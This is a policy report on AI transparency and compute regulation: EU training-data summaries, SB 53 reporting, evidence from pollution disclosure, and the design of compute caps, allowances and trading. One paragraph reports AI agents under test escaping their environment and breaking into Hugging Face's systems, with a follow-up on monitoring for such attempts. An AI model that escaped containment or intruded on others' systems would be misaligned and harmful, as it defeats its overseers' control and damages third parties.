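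In March 2026, seven months after the duty to publish training-data summaries began, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz presented a peer-reviewed study, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They assessed five summaries published by then, mostly from open-source projects. Four passed, and Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI project, got top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published nothing that followed the Commission's template. Small projects had managed to comply, so large companies clearly could have too. The researchers suspected that the large developers were taking advantage of the year before the Commission could penalise them.

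Many of the missing summaries had appeared by 7 August, five days after enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a follow-up that builds on the study, found 39, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. It considered about 20 models to be without a required summary. Taken at face value, this is a filing rate of

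39 / (39 + 20) = 66%.

The rate is approximate because some summaries cover a whole family of models. It also excludes older models, for which enforcement starts in 2027.

The timing suggests that the prospect of penalties persuaded large developers to publish when the legal duty alone had not. But the only evidence is a before-and-after comparison, with no group of similar developers that had the duty but faced no enforcement date. Developers also released new models in the meantime, and some may have needed a year to prepare their documents.

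Most of the new summaries contained little useful detail. The average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer listed the websites its software collected text from, although the template includes this question. Most said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but didn't give the version, so readers can't work out which pages went into the model. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. The graders are campaigning researchers who want fuller disclosure, and the Commission has not published any grades, but anyone can check whether a summary gives a version number.

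A compute form could fail in the same way if it let developers report "up to" some figure, or give one figure for a family of models. The form should require a single figure for each named run, and any report that omits one should be rejected.

Coverage was also uneven. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for the related GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is only a modified version of Luna, the law may not require a summary for it. The researchers found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent. Later in August the Commission wrote to companies that had not published summaries and had stayed out of its informal talks. No later count is known, so it is unclear how many of the 20 missing summaries have appeared since.

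### California's first year

Developers submit the incident reports and risk summaries that SB 53 requires through a portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The page promises confidentiality and gives no figures on submissions. Cal OES will start publishing anonymised totals on incidents in 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Until then, nobody outside the state government can judge whether developers comply or whether officials have learned anything. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and none is known, which could equally mean that developers obey the law or that nobody has checked.

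In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned about the attack anyway, because the companies disclosed it. Drafters can look for such gaps in advance by checking which incidents on a list of plausible ones the law's definition would miss.

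### What disclosure changed in other industries

No evidence yet shows that reporting under these AI rules changes how companies train models. Researchers have measured this kind of effect for pollution, where disclosure rules are older and the data are better. They usually compare how emissions changed after a rule began at companies that had to report and at similar companies that did not. If the reporting companies cut their emissions by 10% and the others by 3%, the estimated effect of the rule is the difference, 7 percentage points. This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the rule.

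*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) examines how the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program affected American power plants. Since 2010, the program has required plants that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions, which the government then publishes. Covered plants reduced their emission rates by about 7% compared with plants outside the program. But owners with both kinds of plant shifted some emissions to the plants that didn't have to report, so part of the measured improvement probably came from moving pollution rather than reducing it. AI developers would create a similar false improvement if they split their runs to stay below a per-model threshold.

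British evidence points to an effect of similar size. From 2013, listed companies incorporated in the United Kingdom had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with other European ones. Both groups had plants in the European Union's emissions trading system, which provided consistent emissions records from before and after the change. The British companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. Figures for individual plants were already public, so the new rule mainly made each company's total easier to see. This suggests that publicity affects emissions even when it adds little new information.

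The US Toxics Release Inventory is better known, but the evidence for its effect is weaker. Since 1987, factories have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade. There are no comparable records from before the program, so it is hard to tell how much of that fall would have happened anyway. Factories are also allowed to estimate their releases instead of measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, measured levels did not fall as much as reported releases.

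The reporting threshold distorts the totals further. A factory has to report a chemical if it processes more than 25,000 pounds of it a year. Suppose a factory that releases 2,000 pounds cuts its processing from 26,000 pounds to 24,000. If releases fall in proportion, they drop to about 1,850 pounds, but the reported figure drops to zero. Bennear (2008, *What Do We Really Know?*) estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in releases in Massachusetts.

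Compute totals would have the same problem. If a developer shrinks a run from 1.05 × 10²⁶ to 0.99 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the total in a register of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP falls by the entire 1.05 × 10²⁶, although actual use fell by only 6 × 10²⁴. Reporting each developer's total annual compute avoids this error.

| Scheme | Comparison group | Estimated effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US greenhouse gas reporting | Power plants outside the program | Emission rates about 7% lower | Owners shifted emissions to plants that did not report |
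| UK company carbon disclosure | Other European companies | Emissions about 8% lower | Covers only listed companies with plants in the trading system |
| US Toxics Release Inventory | None for the headline decline | Reported releases down by nearly half | Self-estimated figures, thresholds, no earlier records |

### Why confidential compute reports may not change conduct

Pollution disclosure seems to work largely because other people see the figures. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) found that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Yang and colleagues found a stronger effect at power plants owned by publicly traded companies, which have more outside investors to answer to. Neighbours, customers and journalists can also put pressure on a polluter once they know what it emits.

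None of these people would see a confidential compute report. It could still change a developer's conduct, because the company has to measure its own use more carefully, a named executive has to sign the figure, and the authority may follow up with questions. The pollution studies did not measure the effects of these pressures separately, so they don't show that a confidential register would reduce compute by 7% or 8%.

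Publishing compute figures might not reduce compute use. Releasing more toxic chemicals rarely helps a factory's reputation, but investors may see a very large training run as proof that a developer is ahead. Rivals might then try to beat a published total, so ranking developers by compute could speed up the race that a government wanted to slow down.

Public pressure is more likely to help where people broadly agree on what good conduct is. With the training-data summaries, for example, researchers could give a well-known company a poor grade and newspapers could report it. Publishing the share of compute that each developer uses for safety might work similarly if auditors checked what developers counted as safety work.

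A government that mainly wants information can accept that reporting rules do not pressure developers to train less. It should judge the reports by what officials learn from them, and use other policies if it also wants to reduce training.

### Whether the early rules improved later ones

SB 53 has clearly influenced other legislators. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report written with a dozen co-authors, says that it inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report presents the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy, by having companies disclose their practices and government bodies verify the claims. (Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the filings, so they know the subject well but are not disinterested.)

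Earlier reporting rules have influenced later ones, but not yet through evidence of their results. New York and Illinois passed their laws before California had published any figures on its own law, so their legislators could copy its design without knowing how well it worked. The state laws also took the 10²⁶ threshold from the executive order, although the federal reporting regime behind it never produced public results.

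After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past another organisation's security controls. The proposal addresses a gap exposed by the attack, which was publicly known, and did not draw on the reports in the state's portal.

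Congressional hearings may soon bring out facts that the confidential filings have not. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats, who will control both chambers from January 2027, have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. In Europe, experts and some governments have asked the Commission to raise its 10²⁵ threshold. The notices could help it decide, because they would show how many models the threshold covers and how far above it most of them are. As of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi.

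### Four indicators for the first two years

An authority that starts a compute register can avoid this shortage of evidence by measuring its own performance from the first day. It would need four indicators and could publish all of them without revealing any developer's compute.

The **filing rate** is the number of reports received divided by the number of runs that developers should have reported. The number of reportable runs has to come from outside the reports, for example from compute providers' records of large customers. If those records indicate 30 runs above the threshold and developers file 27 reports, the filing rate is 90%. The authority should also estimate the share of total compute that the reports cover, because one missing run of 10²⁷ FLOP matters more than three of 10²⁶.

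The European Union faced this problem in its energy reporting scheme for data centres. Operators of centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment had to file their first reports by September 2024. The first round was incomplete, but nobody could calculate the response rate without first estimating how many centres were large enough to be covered. A compute authority that oversees about ten developers can list them all before the first deadline.

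The authority should record how many reports arrive on time and how many days late the others are. Delay matters most for notices due before training. If a notice is due 30 days before a run starts and arrives 40 days late, the run has already been going for 10 days. Late final reports are less harmful in a pure reporting regime, but under an allowance regime they would delay the settling of developers' accounts.

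**Corrections after audit.** For each audited run, the authority can calculate

correction = (reported compute − audited compute) / audited compute.

In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, a developer that reported 40% utilisation when the true figure was 31% would have overstated its compute by 29%. The authority should publish the average size of the errors as well as their signed average, because errors of +29% and −29% average to zero even though both reports are badly wrong. It should also choose some of the audits at random, because reports that look suspicious will have larger errors than the rest.

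The direction of the corrections would become especially informative if the government later introduced allowances, because developers would then have a much stronger reason to understate their compute. If the average correction was close to zero in the first two years and clearly negative afterwards, the authority would have good reason to suspect cheating. It can only make this comparison if it has kept records from before the allowances began.

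Officials should keep a list of decisions that used a compute report, such as an inspection, a request for safety tests or a change to the threshold. For each decision, they should note what they would have done without the report, because they can easily cite one that made no difference. BIS published several intended uses for its survey but no actual ones. If an authority still has no actual uses to list after two years, it should change its questions or stop asking them.

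## Setting a cap and distributing allowances

Once an authority can count compute, it must make eight decisions before it issues allowances: which activity needs them, how large the cap is, how fast it grows, how long a compliance period lasts, who receives the allowances, whether developers may bank them, how many to hold back for new companies, and what the penalty is for a shortfall. It has few models to follow. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, finds that governments rarely use tradable rights outside environmental and natural-resource law, apart from a few cases such as taxi licences, liquor licences and airport landing slots. Three proposals would apply tradable rights to AI, each limiting a different activity.

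### Three proposals

| | Christoph | AI Futures Project (Plan A) | Bornstein and Bedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | High-stakes training runs | Building computing hardware and robots | Running finished models for customers |
| Unit | Compute, multiplied by a risk weight | Chips and robots | Electrical power |
| Cap | No figure | United States in 2032: 5 billion H100-equivalents, 80 million robots | No figure |
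| Growth | No rule | At most fourfold a year | Follows developers' output and an efficiency standard |
| Distribution | Auction | Auction | Free, by benchmarking |
| Use of revenue | Audits and safety work in countries that lack them | A dividend for citizens | No revenue |

**Christoph's risk weights.** Under Christoph's plan, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and cap the total compute for those runs. Independent evaluations would give each developer a multiplier, so that

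allowances needed = compute used × risk weight.

He gives no figures, but suppose a developer uses 400 units of compute and each allowance costs $1 million. It would need 400 allowances at a weight of 1 but only 320 at a weight of 0.8, so better safeguards that earned it the lower weight would save it $80 million.

The weights also change how much compute the cap permits. For example, 1,200 allowances would cover 1,500 units of compute if every developer earned a weight of 0.8. An authority that wants to keep actual compute within the cap would have to rescale the weights so that they average 1 across all the compute used. Developers would then save money only by being safer than their competitors.

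Timing is a harder problem, because a developer needs to know its weight before it starts training, when there is no model to test. The authority could base a provisional weight on the developer's security and past conduct, then correct it after testing the model. But if the model turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer would not have enough allowances to cover the compute it had already used.

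With $80 million depending on one assessment, developers would also pressure the evaluators. Christoph acknowledges the risk of gaming and compares his weights to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans. He concludes that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". That is true only if evaluators can rank developers by risk at least roughly, because otherwise the weights just move money between developers.

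**Plan A** is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as its recommendation for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until 2040. In the scenario, countries limit how many robots and how much computing hardware their companies may build. Permits to build them are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded" (quoted in Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*).

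In the scenario, production may grow at most fourfold a year, and by 2032 a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox give the limit as one doubling a year. Over three years, production could grow 64-fold under the first limit but only 8-fold under the second. They also put economic growth in the scenario at about 85% a year, which is close to a doubling, so their limit may refer to the economy as a whole.

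Plan A's caps are very loose by present standards. Five billion H100-equivalents is about 800 times what the five leading American developers had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Permits are expensive in the scenario because companies want to build faster than the caps allow.

Growiec and colleagues treat the permits as equivalent to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. They think the permits would be harder to evade than a tax, because a company has to buy one before it builds anything. But a building permit doesn't control how a chip is used afterwards. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response, objects that Plan A has almost no detail on how governments would decide which uses of compute to permit.

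Ordinary consumer chips could also become a way around the limit. If production of these chips seemed likely to roughly double, Plan A would bring them into cap-and-trade, have manufacturers redesign them so they can't train AI, or both, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

**Bornstein and Bedi's power allowances.** Bornstein and Bedi would give each large developer

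A = O × B × C

allowances, where O is its output in FLOP, B is a standard amount of power per FLOP, and C is an adjustment that the authority can lower for developers that broke the previous year's limit, for example. Suppose two developers each have an output of 100, and B and C are both 1. Each receives 100 allowances. A developer that needs only 0.8 units of power per unit of output uses 80 and can sell 20, while one that needs 1.2 has to buy 20.

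This formula rewards efficiency but doesn't fix the total number of allowances. If every developer doubled its output, the authority would issue twice as many. Bornstein and Bedi criticise credit programmes, which reward companies for staying below a baseline, because total emissions can still rise as new companies join, but their own formula has a similar weakness. To set a real cap, the authority would have to scale down every developer's award to fit a fixed total.

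### The size of the cap and its growth

An authority setting a cap on training compute starts from the annual totals collected under a reporting regime, but it also has to compare the cap with a forecast of how much compute developers would use without it. That forecast is much less certain than the record of past use. Suppose five developers together used 1,000 units in the year before the scheme, with one unit equal to 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap of 1,200 units lets their compute grow by 20%. If it would otherwise have grown fourfold, to 4,000 units, the cap reduces it by 70%. If it would have grown by only 10%, to 1,100 units, the cap has no effect.

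Capabilities would still rise under a flat cap as algorithms improved. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every year, 1,200 units in the second year achieve as much as 2,400 would have in the first. To hold capabilities steady, the authority would have to halve the cap each year. An authority that wants to slow development should therefore set the cap's growth rate by deciding how fast it wants capabilities to rise and subtracting its best estimate of algorithmic progress.

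Developers plan data centres and large runs well ahead, so the authority should publish the caps for several years at a time. It should also set a date to review those caps, because both forecasts could be badly wrong.

### How the cap determines the price

In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a developer weighs its remaining error, x^(−k), against its running cost, ax. Without trading, its payoff is

u = −x^(−k) − ax.

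At the best value of x, using slightly more compute neither raises nor lowers the payoff, so the slope is zero:

k·x^(−k−1) − a = 0, which gives x* = (k / a)^(1/(k+1)).

With trading, the developer receives F allowances and sells whatever it doesn't use at a price of b. (If it uses more than F, the last term below is negative and shows what it pays for the extra allowances.) Its payoff becomes

u = −x^(−k) − ax + b(F − x),

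and setting the slope to zero gives

x* = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, use falls 29%, from 10 to 7.07. The reduction depends heavily on k, which describes how quickly more compute reduces error. The same price would cut use by 47% if k were 0.1 and by only 16% if k were 3.

Bornstein and Bedi assume the price, but their model can be extended to find the one at which total use equals the cap. If n identical developers share a cap of Q, each uses Q/n, and the price must be

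b = k(n / Q)^(k+1) − a,

or zero if this is negative. The table gives the result for five developers, again with k = 1 and a = 0.01.

| Cap | Use per developer | Allowance price |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.006 |
| 35.4 | 7.07 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.10 |

A price of 0.01 therefore requires a cap 29% below the amount of compute the developers would otherwise have used. With a cap 70% below that amount, as in the example with fourfold growth, an allowance costs ten times as much as running the compute it covers.

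Bornstein and Bedi show that a developer can be better off under the scheme than without it if it gets enough free allowances, but market clearing limits this result too. In this example, a developer would need more than 8.28 free allowances to gain. A cap of 35.4 provides an average of only 7.07 each, so five identical developers can't all gain.

A further extension, which is also not in their paper, concerns how developers earn free allowances. The derivation treats F as a fixed number. Suppose instead that each extra unit of use brings a developer t extra allowances, so that F = F₀ + tx. The payoff is then

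u = −x^(−k) − ax + b(F₀ + tx − x),

and the effective price of using a unit falls from b to b(1 − t). If t is 0.9 and the price stays at 0.01, use falls only from 10 to 9.53. If the authority insists on the original cap of 35.4, the price has to rise tenfold, to 0.1, to bring use down to 7.07.

This is a serious problem for Bornstein and Bedi's own distribution formula. With C set to 1, a developer that exactly meets the efficiency standard gets enough allowances to cover every FLOP it performs. If the authority used current output, t would be 1, and the developer would have no reason to perform fewer operations, though it would still gain by using less power for each one. Bornstein and Bedi mention the European carbon market's two-year average of output as a possible measure, but this would only delay the reward for extra use.

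### The compliance period

One year is a sensible length for a compliance period, and Bornstein and Bedi also use a yearly cycle. Much shorter periods would not work well because very large runs are infrequent. With three-month periods, a developer with 240 allowances a year would receive 60 a quarter, and a single run of 230 units could leave it 170 short even though its annual use was within its allocation.

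A period of three years would avoid this problem, but a developer could use all its allowances in the first year and then lobby for more, or go bankrupt. After a one-year period ends, developers should get another three or four months to file final reports, go through audits and buy any allowances they still need.

### Grandfathering, benchmarking and auctions

Suppose the five developers, A to E, used 400, 250, 200, 100 and 50 units. The authority sets a cap of 1,200 and reserves 5% for new companies, which leaves 1,140. Under grandfathering, each developer gets 1.14 times its past use. The table's figures for benchmarking and auctions also depend on assumptions about each developer's share of total output and the number of allowances it would buy at the auction price.

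| Developer | Past use | Share of output | Grandfathering | Benchmarking | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 35% | 456 | 399 | 520 |
| B | 250 | 25% | 285 | 285 | 330 |
| C | 200 | 15% | 228 | 171 | 150 |
| D | 100 | 15% | 114 | 171 | 100 |
| E | 50 | 10% | 57 | 114 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 1,140 | 1,140 | 1,140 |

If the free awards are fixed amounts and no developer can influence the price, trading leads to the quantities in the last column under all three methods, and only the payments differ. At an illustrative price of $1 million per allowance, E would earn $17 million from sales under grandfathering and $74 million under benchmarking, but would pay $40 million at auction. A would pay $64 million under grandfathering, $121 million under benchmarking and $520 million at auction. The authority would collect $1.14 billion from the auction and nothing from the other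 two methods.

**Grandfathering** favours A, the largest past user, and treats wasteful use the same as productive use. It is simple and causes little initial disruption. But if developers expect it, they have a reason to use more compute during the baseline year. Suppose E runs a pointless job of 10 units. Its share rises from 50/1,000 to 60/1,010, which gives it almost 11 more allowances. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of computing costs, the job would cost about $7 million, and the extra allowances would be worth nearly $11 million each compliance period.

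The usual protection is to choose a baseline from before anyone proposed the scheme. This is difficult for training compute because no authority has reliable totals for those years. The first years of a reporting regime could supply a baseline instead, but developers that expected their allowances to depend on these reports would have a motive to overstate their use. The authority should audit the early reports for exaggeration, even though it will later worry mostly about understatement.

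**Benchmarking** favours D and E, which used the least compute per unit of output. Bornstein and Bedi prefer it to equal shares because a company with hundreds of millions of users would otherwise have to turn customers away. It works for their purpose because an authority can measure how much power a developer needs per FLOP. But a scheme for training compute limits FLOP themselves, so the authority needs another measure of output. If it counted models, developers would release more small ones. Using test scores would encourage them to train for the tests, and using revenue would favour companies that already have many customers.

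Benchmarking can also defeat the purpose of a scheme meant to slow AI development. A developer that gets more capability from each FLOP would earn extra allowances, which it could use to build an even more capable model. That is acceptable if the goal is to save energy.

Bornstein and Bedi would give away allowances mainly to prevent what they call AI leakage, in which developers move abroad to avoid the cost of allowances. Free allowances only help if a developer loses them when it moves, because otherwise it could leave and still sell them. An authority can also reduce leakage by applying its rules to domestic companies wherever they train, as the US Commerce Department's 2024 draft reporting rule did, though a company could still move its headquarters.

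**Auctions** give allowances to the developers that will pay most for them. They don't reward past use or a well-chosen measure of output, and they produce a public price. Their main drawback is that developers must pay before they earn anything from the new model. This is easier for a rich company than for a start-up, even if the start-up has a better project. A developer with enough money could also buy allowances to keep them from rivals.

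Auctions raise revenue, which is part of their appeal in both proposals that use them. Christoph would spend it on auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them, to give more governments a reason to join the scheme. Plan A pays it out to citizens, and in the scenario the dividend reaches $45,000 in 2032.

A developer that needs 230 allowances for one run may have little use for 150, so the auction format needs some care. In a combinatorial auction, bidders can offer a price for a whole package and get all of it or nothing. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) describes a plan to sell computing time this way, because some customers need an uninterrupted stretch while others can pause for a more urgent user. Package bids matter less for allowances, which aren't tied to a particular hour, and a developer can buy missing ones later. They would mostly help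 a developer whose run extends into the next compliance period and needs allowances from both periods.

For training compute, auctions are the best main method, because the other two require either a trustworthy baseline or a good measure of output, and neither exists yet. An authority that needs the industry's support could still give away some allowances at first. For example, it could give away half in the first year and ten percentage points less each year after that. It should fix the free amounts in advance so that developers can't get more free allowances by using more compute.

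### Banking

Banking lets developers save unused allowances for a large run in a later compliance period. Without it, unused allowances become worthless at the end of the period, so developers have a reason to use them on work they don't need, and the price is more likely to collapse just before the deadline. Bornstein and Bedi allow banking but leave it out of their equations because they analyse only one year.

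Banking is riskier for compute than for carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whether a factory emits it this year or next, so shifting emissions by a year matters little. With compute, the size of a single run matters. Suppose A receives 456 allowances a year and saves 114 of them in each of three years. In the fourth year it has

456 + 3 × 114 = 798

allowances, enough for a run of almost 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Total use over the four years stays within the cap, but A's largest possible run is 75% bigger than its annual allocation would allow.

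Better algorithms add to the problem, because a FLOP used later achieves more. If algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every year, a saved allowance would have to lose half its value each year to represent the same progress. A simpler rule would let developers bank at most a tenth of their annual allowances, for one year only. Developer A could then use at most about 500 units of its own allocation in a year. It could still buy more from others, so an authority worried about very large runs would also need a separate limit on run size. A scheme meant only to save electricity could allow much more banking.

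### A reserve for new companies

The reserve in the example contains 60 allowances, which cover 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is less than New York's threshold for a frontier model and about a quarter of the 230 allowances needed for the imaginary run on 100,000 chips. A new company that wanted to do a run of that size would have to buy another 170, probably from the companies it hoped to compete with. A 5% reserve can therefore help a company start experimenting, but not reach the frontier.

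A reserve of 20%, or 240 allowances, would cover one such run a year. It would leave existing developers 960 allowances, slightly fewer than the 1,000 units they used before. The authority has to decide whether it wants new frontier developers. If the scheme is meant to slow development, the authority may prefer a small reserve and accept less competition.

Free distribution doesn't solve this problem, because both grandfathering and benchmarking base allowances on a company's past use or output, and a start-up with neither receives nothing. Bornstein and Bedi expect small, efficient companies to profit by selling surplus allowances, but only companies that are already operating receive any. Plan A helps newcomers by making all AI research public, which the AI Futures Project expects to let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

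The authority also needs to define a new company, using the same tests of ownership and control as in reporting, so that A can't claim allowances from the reserve through a subsidiary. It is better to cancel unclaimed allowances or add them to the next year's reserve than to return them to the existing developers in proportion to their holdings. If they were returned and nobody had claimed any of the reserve, A would receive 24 of the 60 allowances, so it would benefit from keeping new companies out.

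### The penalty for a shortfall

A developer may report its compute honestly and still have too few allowances. If the only penalty is a fine, the developer can pay it and still exceed the cap. Suppose B is 50 allowances short, the market price is $1 million, and the fine is $3 million for each missing allowance. B would pay $150 million, but its extra 50 units would still be over the cap. The authority should therefore also deduct 50 allowances from B's next year's allocation, or make B buy them if it receives none free. Total use over the two years then stays within the cap.

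The fine must exceed what the compute is worth to the developer, which may be far more than the market price. A company close to finishing an important model may value the last 50 units at $5 million each and treat a $3 million fine as an ordinary expense. Christoph proposes escalating penalties and random audits. For example, the fine could start at three times the last auction price and double with each repeat shortfall. Bornstein and Bedi also want harsh penalties but do not suggest a rate.

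Preventing a shortfall is better than punishing it, and prevention is easier with compute than with pollution. A developer already has to report a large run before it starts, so the authority can check that the developer holds enough allowances for the planned total. In the example from the reporting form, the developer would need 210 allowances before training. When the run grew to 230 units, the developer would have to buy another 20 before continuing past 210. If it ignored the limit, the authority could forbid it to use or sell the model until it had handed in the missing allowances. That would threaten the developer's revenue from the model, which is probably larger than any realistic fine.

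### A legal draft of compute quotas

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 wrote some of these choices into law. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule regulated who could import advanced chips, how many, where companies could install them and how they had to secure them. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the rule is useful as a drafting example but provides no evidence of how well such limits work in practice.

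The detailed figures below come from a draft of the rule dated 10 December 2024. Transformer summarised the draft in *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* before the rule came out, and warned that the numbers might still change.

**Country caps.** The draft set no strict limit for close allies such as Britain and Japan, and continued to bar China and Russia from the most advanced chips. It capped every other country at 507 million TPP in 2025, rising to 1.02 billion by 2027. TPP measures the combined speed of the chips, and 507 million TPP equals about 32,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. They could perform as many again the next year, so an authority that wants to cap training compute has to count operations as well as chips.

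**Authorised users.** A company could build beyond a country's cap if its data centres met strict security standards, including a yearly audit by an outside firm. This resembles Christoph's risk weights, except that a company either qualified or didn't. The limit for an authorised cluster rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) at the start of 2025 to 5.06 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) at the start of 2027. This exemption meant that the cap no longer limited a country's total compute. In an allowance regime, the authority would have to subtract exempt compute from the same overall cap.

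Authorised companies also could place at most 25% of their computing power outside the United States and allied countries, and at most 10% in any single country outside that group. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore install up to 250,000 outside the group, with no more than 100,000 in any one country there. The amount a percentage limit allows adjusts automatically as a company grows, but the authority can enforce the limit only if it knows the company's worldwide total.

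The draft would have raised the limits for authorised clusters on a fixed schedule, eightfold in two years or about 2.8-fold a year, with the aim of keeping those clusters roughly 12 months behind the largest ones. That depended on correctly forecasting how fast the largest clusters would grow. Transformer notes Epoch AI's estimate that training compute had grown 4.5-fold a year. If the largest clusters had grown at that rate, they would have become about 20 times as large in two years, and the authorised clusters would have fallen much further behind than the drafters intended.

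A later American policy set its cap as a ratio instead of a path. According to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, companies that export Nvidia's H200 or similar chips to China have had to certify since January 2026 that their sales of a model there are less than half of its total US sales since launch. If American buyers have bought a million chips, the limit is just under 500,000. The government doesn't need a forecast to set this quota, but the quota rises with American sales and has no upper limit. IAPS expects it to improve China's capabilities dramatically.

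A domestic cap on training compute should follow a published path with regular reviews. A cap set as a ratio to developers' own compute use would rise whenever they used more.

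## Trading when only a few developers take part

Trading moves allowances to the developers that value them most only if developers can agree on a price and have no reason to manipulate it. With five frontier developers in the United States, or about eleven worldwide, there may be too few trades to establish a price, one developer may be able to move the price by buying or selling, and a developer may buy allowances mainly to keep them from its rivals. The authority has to tell these problems apart because fixing one can make another worse. No developer is known to have traded a training-compute allowance, so predictions about such a market rest on economic theory and on older allowance markets for pollution and chemicals.

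### An example with five developers

Suppose one large developer and four small ones share a cap of 20 units of compute, and each receives 4 allowances free. A developer already using q units values the next one at 14 − q if it is large and 8 − q if it is small. Before any trade, another unit is worth 10 to the large developer and 4 to each small one, so the large developer should buy.

If all five take the price p as given, each uses compute until the next unit is worth exactly p. The large developer then uses 14 − p units and each small one uses 8 − p. Total use has to equal the cap:

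(14 − p) + 4(8 − p) = 20, so p = 5.2.

The large developer uses 8.8 units and each small one 2.8. The large developer has bought 4.8 allowances, 1.2 from each of the others. The first unit traded creates a gain of 6 (10 − 4) and the last creates none, so the total gain is

½ × 6 × 4.8 = 14.4.

If nobody trades, the developers lose all 14.4. They are then in the same position as under a fixed limit of 4 units each, so a failed market is no worse than equal limits except for the cost of setting it up.

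### Too few trades to reveal a price

The large developer in the example could get all its allowances in four deals. The price of its first purchase could be anything from 4 to 10, depending on who bargains better. An outsider who saw a single deal at 9 would think the cap was far tighter than it is. Four deals a year is realistic for frontier training, because a developer that does one or two large runs a year may need to buy only once.

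Trading also has transaction costs. *Transaction Costs and Tradeable Permits* (Stavins 1995) shows that these costs reduce trading and raise the total cost of meeting a cap. Stavins's summary for a wider audience in *Resources*, *Transaction Costs and Markets for Pollution Control*, names three sources: finding a partner, bargaining, and monitoring the trade. The authority usually pays for the monitoring.

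Suppose each unit traded in the example costs 2 in fees and staff time. Trading then stops once the large developer values a unit only 2 more than the small ones do, which happens after 3.2 units instead of 4.8. The developers spend 6.4 on the trades they make and miss 1.6 in gains from the trades they don't make, losing 8.0 of the possible gain of 14.4. At a cost of 6 per unit, nobody would trade.

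With a constant cost per unit, the large developer ends up with 7.2 units whether it starts with 4 free allowances or none. If brokers discount large orders, the starting distribution affects the outcome. *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (Hahn and Stavins, 2010) explains that starting further from the efficient distribution can then lead to a better final result, because developers trade more and pay less per unit. A laboratory study by Cason and Gangadharan supports these predictions.

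Baudry et al. (2020) describe such frictions as pervasive in real permit markets. For AI developers, ordinary fees should matter little. At the illustrative price of $1 million per allowance, 170 allowances would cost $170 million, and legal fees would be a tiny part of that. Finding a trading partner is also easy when there are only four possible partners. The frictions that could stop a trade are delays in approval and the risk of revealing a planned training run to a rival.

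### One developer moving the price

*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1982 working paper; journal article 1984) analyses a market in which one firm knows it can influence the price and the other firms take the price as given. That firm trades too little, either buying less to keep the price down or selling less to keep it up.

In the example, if the large developer uses Q units, the small ones share the remaining 20 − Q. They will sell at the price that equals the value of their own next unit:

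p = 8 − (20 − Q)/4 = 3 + Q/4.

The large developer pays this price on the Q − 4 allowances that it buys. One more unit costs it the price itself, plus a small increase on every other unit it is buying:

(3 + Q/4) + (Q − 4)/4 = 2 + Q/2.

It stops when this equals the value of the unit:

14 − Q = 2 + Q/2, so Q = 8 and p = 5.0.

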